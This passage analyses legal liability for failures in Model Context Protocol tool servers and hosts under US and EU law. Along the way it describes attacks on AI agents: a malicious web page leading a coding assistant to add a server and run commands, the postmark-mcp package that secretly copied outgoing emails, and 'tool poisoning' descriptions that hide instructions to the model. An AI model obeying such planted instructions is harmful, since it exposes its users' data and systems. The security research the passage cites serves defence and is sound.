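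OX's advisory has 17 entries for affected products, 12 of which have a CVE. LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to different models, let any logged-in user supply a command. Bisheng also required a login, but anyone could register. DocsGPT's web page didn't offer STDIO, but the program behind it accepted STDIO settings from anyone who altered the request.

Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability can depend on a single click. A malicious web page could make Windsurf, a coding assistant, add a server and run a command without any click from the user, and this flaw received a CVE. OX reports that Cursor, Claude Code and several similar products needed at least one click, even if the user didn't know what the change would do. Their makers did not count this as a vulnerability, because the user had allowed the change.

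Other researchers had already reported five flaws of the same kind, one at a time. One was in MCP Inspector, Anthropic's own tool for testing servers, and its maintainers fixed it. The best argument for changing the default is that a mistake repeated this often is hard to blame on a few careless programmers.

Fixing the flaw was left to individual projects. In the table of ten products that OX published in April, three had a patch, one had added a warning and six were marked only as reported. The NSA sensibly advises organisations to follow CVEs and keep an inventory of their MCP software. But a company that relied on CVEs alone would have missed five of the 17 entries in OX's advisory. One of the five was LangFlow, a tool for building agents, where OX rated the flaw critical.

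### Can the author or steward of a standard be liable?

OX's report names Anthropic, but the Agentic AI Foundation had taken over MCP a month before OX first complained. The foundation's board decides on budgets and membership. MCP's maintainers, some of whom work for Anthropic and other companies that sell MCP products, still make the technical decisions through public proposals like Delimarsky's. A claimant might therefore sue the foundation for leaving the original design in place, or Anthropic for creating it, since giving a project away does not cancel its author's liability for earlier actions.

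The licences are an obstacle to claims over a flaw in the protocol. Anthropic released MCP under the MIT License, and the project has been moving to the Apache License 2.0 for new code and specification text. Both licences offer the work "as is", without warranties, and exclude liability for damages. Apache's exclusion doesn't apply where the law requires liability, for example for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. These terms may bind the software company, which used the kit to write its host, but they are much less likely to bind someone who never accepted the licence, such as the supplier waiting for its 40,000 euros.

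That person would need a claim in tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives some open-source stewards duties by statute, but in the United States the natural starting point is section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. It concerns a party that undertakes a service for somebody else, even free of charge, and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect third persons or their property. If that party is careless, it can be liable to an injured third person in any of three situations:

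- its carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- it had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the injured person;
- the harm happened because somebody relied on its work.

Section 324A covers only physical harm, so it would not help anyone recover the money lost in the payment case. It could matter if an agent used MCP to control a furnace or an insulin pump, but the claimant would still have to show that the maintainers had undertaken to protect people. The maintainers publish security rules and coordinate repairs, which helps the claimant. They also state that STDIO is not a sandbox, which makes it harder to argue that anyone reasonably relied on it as one. Awkwardly, a steward that promises less protection may therefore face less liability.

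American courts have disagreed about whether organisations that write safety standards can be held responsible for harm. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), a patient had contracted HIV from a blood transfusion in 1984. The association had not told its members to use an available indirect test that might have screened out infected blood. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the association owed the patient a duty of care, and upheld a verdict that assigned it 30% of the responsibility. The court stressed the association's power, noting that it inspected and accredited blood banks and that governments relied heavily on its standards.

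In *Meneely v. S.R. Smith* (2000), a teenager was paralysed after diving into a home swimming pool. The pool and its diving board met the standard of a trade association, the National Spa and Pool Institute, which knew of research showing that the combination was dangerous for some divers. An appeals court in Washington State found that the association owed a duty because the industry relied on its standard, even though the association couldn't force anybody to follow it. By contrast, in *Meyers v. Donnatacci* (1987), a New Jersey trial court had found that the same association owed no duty to an injured diver because it had no control over the companies that built pools.

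*Snyder* is a weak precedent against MCP's steward, which doesn't license or inspect hosts and hasn't been given a comparable role by regulators. *Meneely* is closer, because MCP and the pool standard are both voluntary and both specify how separate manufacturers should make parts that work together. Reliance would be easy to argue, since OpenAI, Google and most major AI coding tools have adopted the protocol, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic also had notice of the danger from OX's January report, much as the pool association did from the research.

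Hirschberg's point that other tools behave the same way would help the defence but wouldn't settle the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, although most of the industry didn't supply them either. A defendant could also point out that the pool and board were dangerous when people used them as the standard intended, whereas STDIO harms people mainly when a developer exposes it to strangers. The CVE records list the developers' products, which would support that defence.

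No reported court decision appears to have applied section 324A, *Snyder* or *Meneely* to the author or steward of a software protocol. A claim for a purely financial loss like the one in the payment case would probably fail. A claimant would have the best chance if they had suffered physical harm, had never accepted the licence, and could show that the maintainers knew of the danger and could easily have reduced it.

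## Who answers for a faulty or malicious tool server?

Since a claim over the protocol itself has poor prospects, an injured party will probably look next at the author of the tool server that failed. The strength of that claim depends heavily on what the author knew. The volunteer's invoice server could go wrong in any of these ways:

| Failure | Example | What the author knew |
|---|---|---|
| Honest bug | The server returns the account number from another company's invoice, as in variant A | Nothing |
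| Neglect | A user reports the bug, but nobody publishes a corrected version | About the bug, if the author still reads reports |
| Misleading tool description | The description promises only to read invoices, but the tool also marks them as paid | Possibly nothing, if the author forgot to update the text |
| Malicious update | A new version swaps suppliers' account numbers for the author's own | Everything |

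The wholesaler would see a wrong account number whether the cause was a bug or a malicious update, and somebody would have to read the code to tell which it was.

### The postmark-mcp case

Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, had put an experimental tool server on the code-sharing site GitHub so that AI assistants could send messages through its service. It had not published the server on npm, the main catalogue of JavaScript packages. On 15 September 2025, a user called "phanpak" uploaded a copy to npm as postmark-mcp. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package.

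The security company Koi, which discovered the theft, found that the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, published on 17 September, added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an outside address. The assistant using the tool received only confirmation that its message had been sent.

According to Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025), the uploader published all the clean versions within about two days. That doesn't fit Koi's description of a developer who patiently earned people's trust. Koi also warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. The package had disappeared from npm by 25 September, so the malicious versions were available for eight days at most. A company that waited two weeks before installing any new package would have avoided this one.

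Estimates of the damage are rough. Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in use, and estimated that 300 organisations were together sending the thief between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) puts total downloads of the package at 1,643. Neither download count measures how many people sent email through it.

Koi reported the package to npm and wrote to the uploader, who deleted it without replying. The deletion stopped new installations but left existing copies running, so each user had to find and remove their own. OSV, a public database of flawed and malicious packages, added an entry for it on 26 September (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025).

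When The Hacker News reported the case, the uploader's account still had 31 other packages on npm. No charges or lawsuit against the uploader appear to have been reported. The package's files listed the author as a developer who also signed Postmark's write-up of its genuine server, presumably because the uploader had copied the files without changing the name. An analyst who relied on the author field would have accused the wrong person.

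The method has since reappeared. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records a package that imitated the name of an official MCP database server and sent out information about any computer that installed it.

### Who writes tool servers, and how many have flaws?

Most public servers seem to be small projects. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) attributes most of them to independent developers and research teams but gives no count. In *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026) found 131,727 active code repositories related to MCP on GitHub in June 2026, including hosts and other MCP software as well as servers. They excluded 75% of these as likely toys or experiments because each had fewer than three stars (GitHub's version of a "like"), fewer than three contributors and fewer than 50 saved changes.

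Better-established servers have slightly larger teams. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a median of two contributors among 1,899 open-source servers. *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub* (2026) reports a median of four, but its projects have a median of 156 stars, compared with one star for servers in the official registry, according to *Same Name, Different Server*.

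There is less evidence about licences. According to *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), most of the servers bundled with MCP-Bench, a set of test tasks for agents, use the MIT License. The fake Postmark package also used it.

Estimates conflict on how many servers have active maintainers. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that developers had updated 40.9% of servers within the previous 90 days and had left 21.9% untouched for more than a year. MCP was only ten months old when the study appeared, so some of the projects in the second group probably weren't MCP servers. In *Same Name, Different Server*, the median project's last update came 16 days before the August 2026 count. But frequent updates don't guarantee that a server works, as Afsar's random sample showed.

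Hasan and colleagues and *Same Name, Different Server* both looked for security flaws. Other studies that did so include *Hunt Them All*, by the security researchers Oliveira and Fiser, and *Agent Smith in Action*, by Zha, Li and colleagues (2026).

| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source servers, June 2025 | General-purpose code scanner | 7.2% had a security flaw |
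| *Same Name, Different Server* | 14,353 servers from the official registry, August 2026 | Search for risky code patterns, corrected by checking a sample by hand | About 7.6% had a serious flaw |
| Oliveira and Fiser | About 19,000 repositories | AI agents, with people reviewing 438 of their reports | Estimated 600 to 1,650 exploitable flaws |
| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 servers | Code analysis helped by a language model, with people testing 150 reports | 124 of the 150 reports were correct |

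The two percentages are close by coincidence. Hasan and colleagues most often found exposed passwords and keys, whereas most of the serious flaws reported in *Same Name, Different Server* involve servers open to the network without adequate access controls. Oliveira and Fiser decided not to count missing logins as flaws. Their estimate is also shaky because they applied the share of suspected flaws they confirmed (93 of 2,287, or 4.1%) to the number of repositories instead of the number of suspected flaws.

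Zha and colleagues also identify a type of flaw that checking each tool separately would miss. In 31% of their scanner's reports, the danger came from using several of a server's tools in sequence. People tested 20 of these reports and confirmed 19.

Evidence on deliberately misleading descriptions is mixed. Hasan and colleagues' second scanner flagged 5.5% of servers for "tool poisoning", meaning descriptions with hidden instructions to the model. *Same Name, Different Server* found no obvious cases among 14,353 servers, though its method would miss disguised ones. Neither result is much evidence about packages like postmark-mcp, where the theft was in the code and the description looked normal. Missing information is a more ordinary problem. Afsar found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools lacked the optional labels that indicate to a host whether a tool can, for example, delete data.

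Few of these flaws reach public records. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) searched the CVE catalogue and 100 popular projects and collected only 53 vulnerabilities, in 45 servers. A wholesaler that found no recorded flaws in its invoice server would therefore have little evidence that the server was safe.

### What registries check

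The official registry's check on names makes impersonation harder. It would have stopped the uploader of postmark-mcp from listing it under a name tied to Postmark's web address, but it would not have caught the extra line of code.

Most other registries are lists of links. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) collected 67,057 listings in mid-2025. Among registries that only index servers, 99% of listings pointed to public code on GitHub, which the server's author can change after the registry accepts the listing.

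An unknown publisher can easily get a server listed, as OX Security showed when nine of eleven registries accepted its harmless test server. The test doesn't show that the registries would list obvious malware, since a reviewer who read the harmless server's code might reasonably have accepted it too.

A check made when a server is listed also goes out of date. *Same Name, Different Server* found that 40.6% of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. The registry entries for 370 of them now sent users to a different host computer. Most of these were probably routine moves, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a move from a takeover.

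### Suing the author under American law

Liability law in the United States is mostly state law, so results vary. Suppose that it governs the payment case, despite the euros.

The wholesaler would like the invoice server to count as a product, because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it wasn't careless. The Restatement (Third) of Torts defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially. Other things, such as electricity, also count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property.

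Software fits this definition awkwardly. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued over a risk-scoring tool that New Jersey courts had used before releasing the man accused of killing her son. A federal appeals court held, in a non-precedential ruling, that the tool was not a product, partly because nobody distributed it commercially. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the design of a commercial chatbot app to proceed. The EU's new product liability rules explicitly count software as a product.

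The volunteer's server is closer to the tool in *Rodgers*, because the volunteer gave it away and had no business to promote. A company that offers a free server to attract customers to its paid service has a weaker defence. A remote server such as the bank's looks more like a service, because the customer never receives a copy, and strict product liability usually doesn't apply to services. According to Afsar, almost half the servers in the official registry were remote-only in August 2026.

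Even if the server is a product, it is only one part of the wholesaler's payment system. The component-parts doctrine protects the maker of a sound part that somebody else built into a dangerous whole. The maker is liable only if the part was defective, or if the maker substantially participated in the integration and the integration made the whole defective.

This doctrine doesn't help the volunteer in variant A, because the server returned the wrong number. It would help in the earlier example where one server reported cents and the other expected euros. Each server worked as documented and neither author helped connect them, so neither would be responsible for the combination. The doctrine helps less with the flaws Zha and colleagues found, because the tools in each sequence came from the same server.

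The economic loss rule is a bigger obstacle because it generally bars tort claims, whether for carelessness or for a defective product, by people who have lost only money. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court rejected product liability claims over ship turbines that had damaged only themselves, reasoning that commercial buyers can protect themselves by contract.

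That reason is weak in the payment case, where the wholesaler and the volunteer never negotiated. But courts also apply the rule between strangers, because one mistake can cause financial losses to an unlimited number of people. The wholesaler's loss of 40,000 euros was purely financial, so the rule would probably defeat its claim even if it could prove the volunteer was careless.

The most promising exception is negligent misrepresentation. Under section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who carelessly supplies false information to guide others in business can be liable for their financial losses. A wrong account number fits this description well. However, the supplier must have been acting in the course of business or had some other financial interest, and neither was true of the volunteer. A company that charges for an invoice server would be more likely to be liable.

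An open-source licence such as the MIT licence gives the volunteer another defence, because it excludes warranties and tort liability. The warranty exclusion adds little here, since the usual implied promise that goods are fit for ordinary use arises only when a merchant sells them. The tort exclusion matters more, but courts generally refuse to enforce such terms for harm caused intentionally or recklessly.

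American law doesn't generally require people to keep repairing something they gave away, so it is difficult to bring a claim against a volunteer for neglecting a free tool server. A volunteer who loses interest is probably not liable, but one who knows that the server misdirects payments and still advertises it as reliable might be liable for fraud or recklessness.

A malicious author loses most of these protections. The victims of postmark-mcp could plausibly sue for fraud, and perhaps under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows civil claims for certain losses of at least $5,000 in a year. The Act expressly bars claims under it for negligent software design, so it would not help people harmed by an author who was merely careless.

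The victims would still have to find the thief. A court can order GitHub or npm to hand over account details, but these may lead only to a throwaway email address or to another country. Remote servers can also disappear. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 41.6% of the internet-facing servers it studied were gone within about three days.

### Is a registry a seller or a publisher?

A registry is easier to find than an anonymous author, and product liability can extend to sellers as well as makers. American courts have disagreed about whether online marketplaces count as sellers. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be liable for another company's exploding laptop battery because it had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped the parcel. In *Erie Insurance v. Amazon* (2019), a federal appeals court applying Maryland law decided that Amazon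 was not the seller of a faulty headlamp that it had never owned. The official MCP registry would have a strong defense under either approach, since it takes no payment and holds no code.

It is more like a publisher, which gives it a strong defence. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information somebody else provided. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), people had lost cryptocurrency through a fake wallet app in Apple's App Store, much as postmark-mcp's users lost their emails. A federal appeals court held that section 230 barred claims that Apple should have vetted the app better.

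In *Diep*, Section 230 did not protect Apple from claims about its own assurances that its store was safe, although those claims failed for other reasons. A registry that labels a server "verified" or "secure" is likewise responsible for that claim. The official registry makes no such promise about code, and AI vendors' connector directories have their own contract terms.

### Who paid for Log4j?

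Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to keep logs. Volunteers maintain it through the non-profit Apache Software Foundation, which releases it under the Apache License. In December 2021, the public learned of a flaw that could let an outsider take over a computer by getting it to log a certain kind of text.

The volunteers quickly published a fix, then several more as people found related problems. Finding and replacing the component in all the software that contained it took more work. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

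Nobody appears to have recovered these costs from Apache or its volunteers. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, instead warned companies in January 2022 that it would pursue those that failed to take reasonable steps against the flaw. It cited Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had not fixed a known flaw in another free Apache component. Criminals then stole data on about 147 million people, and in 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million.

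A company that uses tool servers is in a similar legal position but may find the practical work harder. Log4j was famous and its flaw had a searchable CVE number, while a volunteer's invoice server might have 50 users and no entry in any vulnerability database. Companies may also struggle to list the servers they depend on, because the files that record them go by different names. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that the most common name appeared in only 30.7% of the projects that used such a file.

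Log4j, however, was often buried several layers deep in other companies' products. The wholesaler chose and installed its invoice server itself, so it at least has a chance of knowing the server is there.

### The 40,000 euros in variant A

The wholesaler would probably bear the loss in variant A. It still owes the supplier 40,000 euros, since paying a stranger doesn't settle the debt. Its claim against the volunteer would probably fail because of the economic loss rule and the licence, and its claim against the registry because of section 230. Even if it won against the volunteer, who has only 2,000 euros in the earlier example, it would recover 5% of its money and might spend more than that on lawyers.

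If the volunteer had planted the wrong account number deliberately, the wholesaler would have a good claim for fraud, though it might not be able to collect. If a software vendor had supplied the server for a fee, the wholesaler could sue for breach of contract, and the vendor would be more likely to have money or insurance. As things stand, the wholesaler's only contracts are with the software company and the bank. Neither wrote the faulty code, so the wholesaler would have to show that one of them had promised to check what the invoice server returned, or to cover the loss if nobody did.

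## What do European product, cybersecurity and data laws add?

If everyone in the payment case is in the European Union, three EU laws could apply. The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for businesses that supply software, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data. Nannini, Smith and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that a single agent can fall under all three. They argue that an agent's legal duties depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and the people it affects, rather than on how it is built.

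None of these laws is likely to get the wholesaler its 40,000 euros back, but they would be more help to a family whose home assistant deleted their photographs.

### Software becomes a product

An EU directive works mainly through the national laws that member states must pass to carry it out. The EU's directive on *liability for defective products* (2024) replaces one from 1985 and keeps its central rule that the manufacturer of a defective product owes compensation even if it was careful.

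The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December in the original text. Older products stay under the old rules, but an update that substantially changes a program can bring it under the new ones.

Under the Directive, software now counts as a product whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet, so a remote tool server can be a product. American courts are divided on whether software is a product. Information alone is not a product, so the Directive doesn't cover an e-book or bare source code.

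Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how other products may affect it if people can be expected to use them together. This test suits MCP well, since a host maker knows its product will run with servers it has never seen. A warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

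The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It therefore doesn't cover the volunteer's invoice server, even if the volunteer uploads it to a public repository. But a company that gives away a tool server as part of its business is probably covered, because commercial supply can be free of charge. Software supplied in exchange for personal data is covered too, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

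### Why the wholesaler has no claim

The payment case falls outside the Directive for two separate reasons. Only natural persons can be injured parties, and the wholesaler is a company. The Directive also compensates only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, which excludes purely financial loss.

The claim would still fail if only one fact changed. A pensioner whose agent sent 400 euros to the wrong account would be a natural person, but the loss would still be purely financial. If the invoice server had wiped the wholesaler's archive, the wholesaler would have lost data, but it would still be a company and the data would be for professional use.

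The wholesaler would have to rely on its contracts and on national law, which the Directive leaves in place. National laws differ on whether a careless party must pay for a purely financial loss to someone it has no contract with. French law generally allows such claims, while German law mostly rejects them unless the defendant broke a protective statute or caused the loss deliberately.

### A family loses its photographs

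Suppose that a family buys a home assistant from an electronics company. The assistant uses a language model from an AI company and accesses the family's photographs through a storage company's tool server. The father asks it to remove duplicates. A bug in the server marks every photograph as a duplicate, and the assistant deletes them all. The family has no back-up and pays 1,800 euros to a recovery firm, which restores most of the photographs.

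The family can claim the 1,800 euros because the Directive covers the cost of restoring lost data. The new rules drop the old 500-euro deductible for property damage, as Januschewsky notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). If the family could have downloaded the pictures again for free, it would normally have no material loss to claim. Compensation for the pictures' sentimental value depends on national law.

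If the mother sells some of the pictures as a part-time photographer, the family can't claim for those files, because the Directive excludes data with any professional use. It excludes other property only when it is used exclusively for professional purposes, so a camera that she uses both at work and at home would still qualify.

Who has to pay depends on who wrote the server and how it was connected to the assistant:

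| Who wrote the storage server? | How did it reach the assistant? | Is the electronics company liable for the server's defect? | Is the server author liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage company | The electronics company built it in or presented it as part of the product | Yes | Yes |
| Storage company | The family connected it independently | Probably not | Yes, as the manufacturer of a separate product |
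| Volunteer | The electronics company built it in | Yes | No |
| Volunteer | The family found it in a registry | Probably not | No |

A manufacturer answers for a defective component within the "manufacturer's control", meaning that the manufacturer connected the component itself, or authorised or consented to somebody else doing so. European Union lawmakers added that a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit a component. A host maker that supports MCP and leaves the choice of servers to its customers therefore probably hasn't consented to any particular server.

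At the other extreme, a television maker might present its television as including a video application that the buyer has to download from another company. If the application is defective, the television maker is liable alongside the application's maker.

Many AI products fall between these examples. A host might have a built-in directory of reviewed tool servers that users can connect with one click. Courts will have to decide whether the host maker is recommending those servers or presenting them as part of its product. Awkwardly, a host maker that reviews servers and promotes them as features may take on more liability under this rule than one that allows any server.

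The electronics company can still be liable for its own product. A family could argue that, regardless of who wrote the server, an assistant is defective if it deletes 20,000 photographs without asking for confirmation or providing a way to undo the deletion. This seems to be the family's best argument in the case described in the last row of the table, where nobody is liable for the server itself.

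The same rules help the family if the model made the mistake. The AI company's model is a software component that the electronics company chose, so both companies can be liable if a defect in the model made the assistant defective. The family needs no contract with either company. However, a component maker has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the finished product. The AI company might argue, for example, that the electronics company had removed a confirmation step that the model was supposed to trigger.

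### Dividing the bill

When two companies are liable for the same damage, their liability is joint and several, so the family can recover all 1,800 euros from either. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law. If the electronics company paid and a court put two-thirds of the responsibility on the storage company, the electronics company could recover 1,200 euros. If the storage company had gone bankrupt, the electronics company would bear that loss instead of the family.

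A small software firm can protect itself by getting the manufacturer that integrates its program to waive this right of recourse in their contract. The waiver is valid under the Directive if the firm was a micro or small enterprise when it put the component on the market. Without a waiver, one claim passed on by a large manufacturer could ruin a small supplier of tool servers. The waiver does not affect the family's claim.

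No company can use its terms of service to limit or exclude its liability to the family under the Directive. The "as is" clause in an open-source licence can't do so either if the software was supplied commercially.

A court can reduce the compensation if the family was also at fault, for instance by ignoring an update that would have prevented the loss. Whether the father was at fault for approving the deletion would depend on what the assistant showed him. The Directive treats some inattention as foreseeable, so a careless click wouldn't automatically excuse a poor design. If a hacker exploited a flaw in the server, the hacker's role would not reduce what the manufacturer owed.

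If the server's manufacturer is outside the EU, the family can claim against its importer or authorised representative in the EU. Distributors and some online marketplaces are liable only if they fail to identify a responsible company or their own supplier within a month of the family's request. The official MCP registry probably falls outside these rules because it doesn't supply servers commercially or let consumers buy anything.

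### Proving which product was defective

The family must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be hard without the companies' records. If the family presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court can also require the defendant, as far as is proportionate, to compile technical records into a form the family and the judge can understand, and it can restrict who sees trade secrets.

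The Directive also lets courts presume some of what the family would otherwise have to prove. A court must presume a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage.

Deleting a whole collection when asked to remove duplicates looks like an obvious malfunction, at least of the assistant. Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of that defect.

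A further presumption applies in complex cases. If proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the family only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. It doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes proof hard. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules were written largely for one manufacturer with one product, and they work less well when separate companies may be responsible. Suppose the family connected the storage server themselves, the records are gone, and the assistant and the server are equally likely to have caused the deletion. Joint and several liability doesn't solve this, because it applies only to companies that are already liable. The Directive doesn't define "likely", so one court might decide that an even chance is enough against both companies, while another might decide that it isn't enough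 against either.

The Directive similarly limits disclosure to evidence from the company the family is suing, and leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The family therefore has good reason to include the host maker in its claim, since normally only the host has access to the whole chain of tool calls. If the host keeps no log, its maker has nothing to disclose, but if another law requires the log, its absence leads to a presumption that the product was defective.

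### Which member states have written the Directive into law?

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass their national laws, and many seem likely to miss the deadline. In early September, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve states had drafts, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland. Seven, including France, Ireland and Austria, had taken only first steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

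Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, passed the implementing law in the second week of October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but Januschewsky found on 4 December that the government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament.

The family could be worse off if its country is late in passing a law to implement the Directive. Directives bind states, so a family can't normally rely on one directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows, but an old statute's wording may not cover deleted photographs. The family might then have a claim against the state for missing the deadline, though recovering 1,800 euros that way would be slow.

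The national laws will also differ, although the Directive generally forbids stricter or looser rules. Reed Smith lawyers Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) report that the Finnish and Swedish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the test for complex cases. That would make the presumption easier to obtain, and the EU's courts may have to decide whether it is allowed. Finland will also keep denying manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, and the Directive expressly permits this denial.

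### When is a tool server covered by the Cyber Resilience Act?

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is meant to keep insecure products off the market. It is a regulation, so it applies without national implementing laws. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027. Authorities can fine companies that break them, but the Act itself does not entitle an injured person to compensation. A breach may still help that person's claim, because breaking a mandatory safety rule can trigger the Product Liability Directive's presumption that a product is defective.

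The Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning software or hardware that connects to a device or network and is supplied commercially in the EU. Every tool server is made to connect to other software, so whether the Act covers a server that users install on their own computers depends mainly on whether it is supplied commercially. The Act clearly covers a company that sells such a server, but it does not cover a volunteer who publishes one without making money from it, even if the volunteer issues regular releases or accepts donations that only cover costs. Giving a server away in order to sell another service through it probably counts as commercial.

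The Cyber Resilience Act covers remote processing only as part of a product, and only if the product's manufacturer designed the processing or had it designed and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. If the storage company's own phone app depends on its server, the server is part of that app. If only other companies' assistants use the server, it is probably a cloud service outside the Act, though medium-sized and larger cloud providers have security duties under a separate directive, NIS2. A remote server can therefore be a product under the Product Liability Directive but not under the Cyber Resilience Act, which matters for MCP because many of its servers are remote-only.

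### Checking other people's components

A manufacturer must use due diligence when it builds third-party components into its product, including components that volunteers wrote. Depending on the risk, the Act suggests that it check:

- whether the component has the CE marking, by which a manufacturer declares that it meets EU requirements;
- whether it gets regular security updates;
- whether public databases list any vulnerabilities in it;
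- whether it passes additional security tests.

If the manufacturer finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell whoever maintains the component, fix the problem in its own product and share any code it wrote for the fix. A volunteer maintainer could therefore get free repairs from a company with more money and staff. Checking public vulnerability databases is less useful for tool servers, because few of their flaws are listed.

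This duty to check components covers the parts that a manufacturer integrates while it designs and develops its product. In the payment case, it would have applied to the software company if the company had shipped the invoice server with its host, but the wholesaler installed the server afterwards. The software company would still have to consider foreseeable connections in its own risk assessment, but the Act doesn't clearly require it to inspect every server that a customer might add. The wholesaler has no duty under the Act to check the server, because it only uses the software and isn't a manufacturer.

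The Act would have little effect on variant A in any case. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A bug that occasionally returns the wrong account number is serious, but it is a vulnerability only if an attacker could use it.

### Lighter duties for stewards

The Act separately defines an "open-source software steward" as a legal person, other than the manufacturer, that provides sustained support for particular open-source products intended for commercial use and helps to keep them viable. The Agentic AI Foundation appears to fit this description for the official MCP software kits. The protocol's specification is a document rather than software, so it probably isn't a product under the Act.

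A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy, encourage developers to handle and report vulnerabilities, and cooperate with the authorities. MCP's security policy already does part of this. None of these duties would clearly require the maintainers to change how the kits start local servers, the change OX Security wanted.

Authorities can't fine stewards for breaking the Act. The original text of this exemption didn't mention the paragraph with the highest fines, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) fixed the omission. The same correction protects micro and small manufacturers from fines for missing the Act's 24-hour reporting deadline.

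### The reporting duty

Since 11 September 2026, more than a year before the rest of the Act applies to them, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, including in products that were already on the market. They report through a shared platform to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

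The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available for a vulnerability, and within a month of the 72-hour notification for an incident. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and the authorities can tell them if the manufacturer doesn't.

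Stewards have a narrower reporting duty, which covers exploited vulnerabilities in software they help develop and severe incidents that affect the systems they provide for developing it. The Act sets out this duty in its article on stewards, but only its article on reporting has the early start date. On a literal reading, then, stewards do not have to report until December 2027.

The postmark-mcp theft shows a gap in the reporting rules. The person who published the package was the thief and was unlikely to report it. Postmark had not made the package, so it would have had no duty to report the theft as the manufacturer. Koi, which discovered the theft, could have reported it voluntarily. A company that built the package into its own commercial product would have had to report within 24 hours of learning of the theft, and its users would probably have heard sooner. Companies that installed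 the package directly would have had no such supplier to warn them.

### Who is responsible when a tool server leaks personal data?

Under the GDPR, a "controller" decides why and how to use personal data, and a "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf. The roles depend on what each party actually does, even if a contract labels them differently.

Asana, which sells software for organising work, had an early incident of this kind. On 1 May 2025 it launched an MCP server that let customers' AI assistants read and update their projects. On 4 June it found a bug that could have shown one organisation's information to MCP users at another, and it took the server offline until 17 June. Asana said about 1,000 customers were affected and attributed the exposure to its own software rather than a hacker.

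Each customer was normally the controller of the personal data in its projects, such as employees' names and notes about clients, and Asana was the processor. Processors have their own duty to keep data secure, and Asana wrote and ran the faulty server, so a regulator would naturally pursue Asana first. The customers chose to put the data there, but they could not have inspected or repaired the code that separated one organisation's data from another's.

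The customers still had to decide whether to report the breach. A controller must report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A processor must tell its controllers without undue delay. According to press reports, Asana notified customers on 16 June, 12 days after it found the bug. It may have needed time to work out who was affected, but most customers could not have known they had anything to report until Asana told them.

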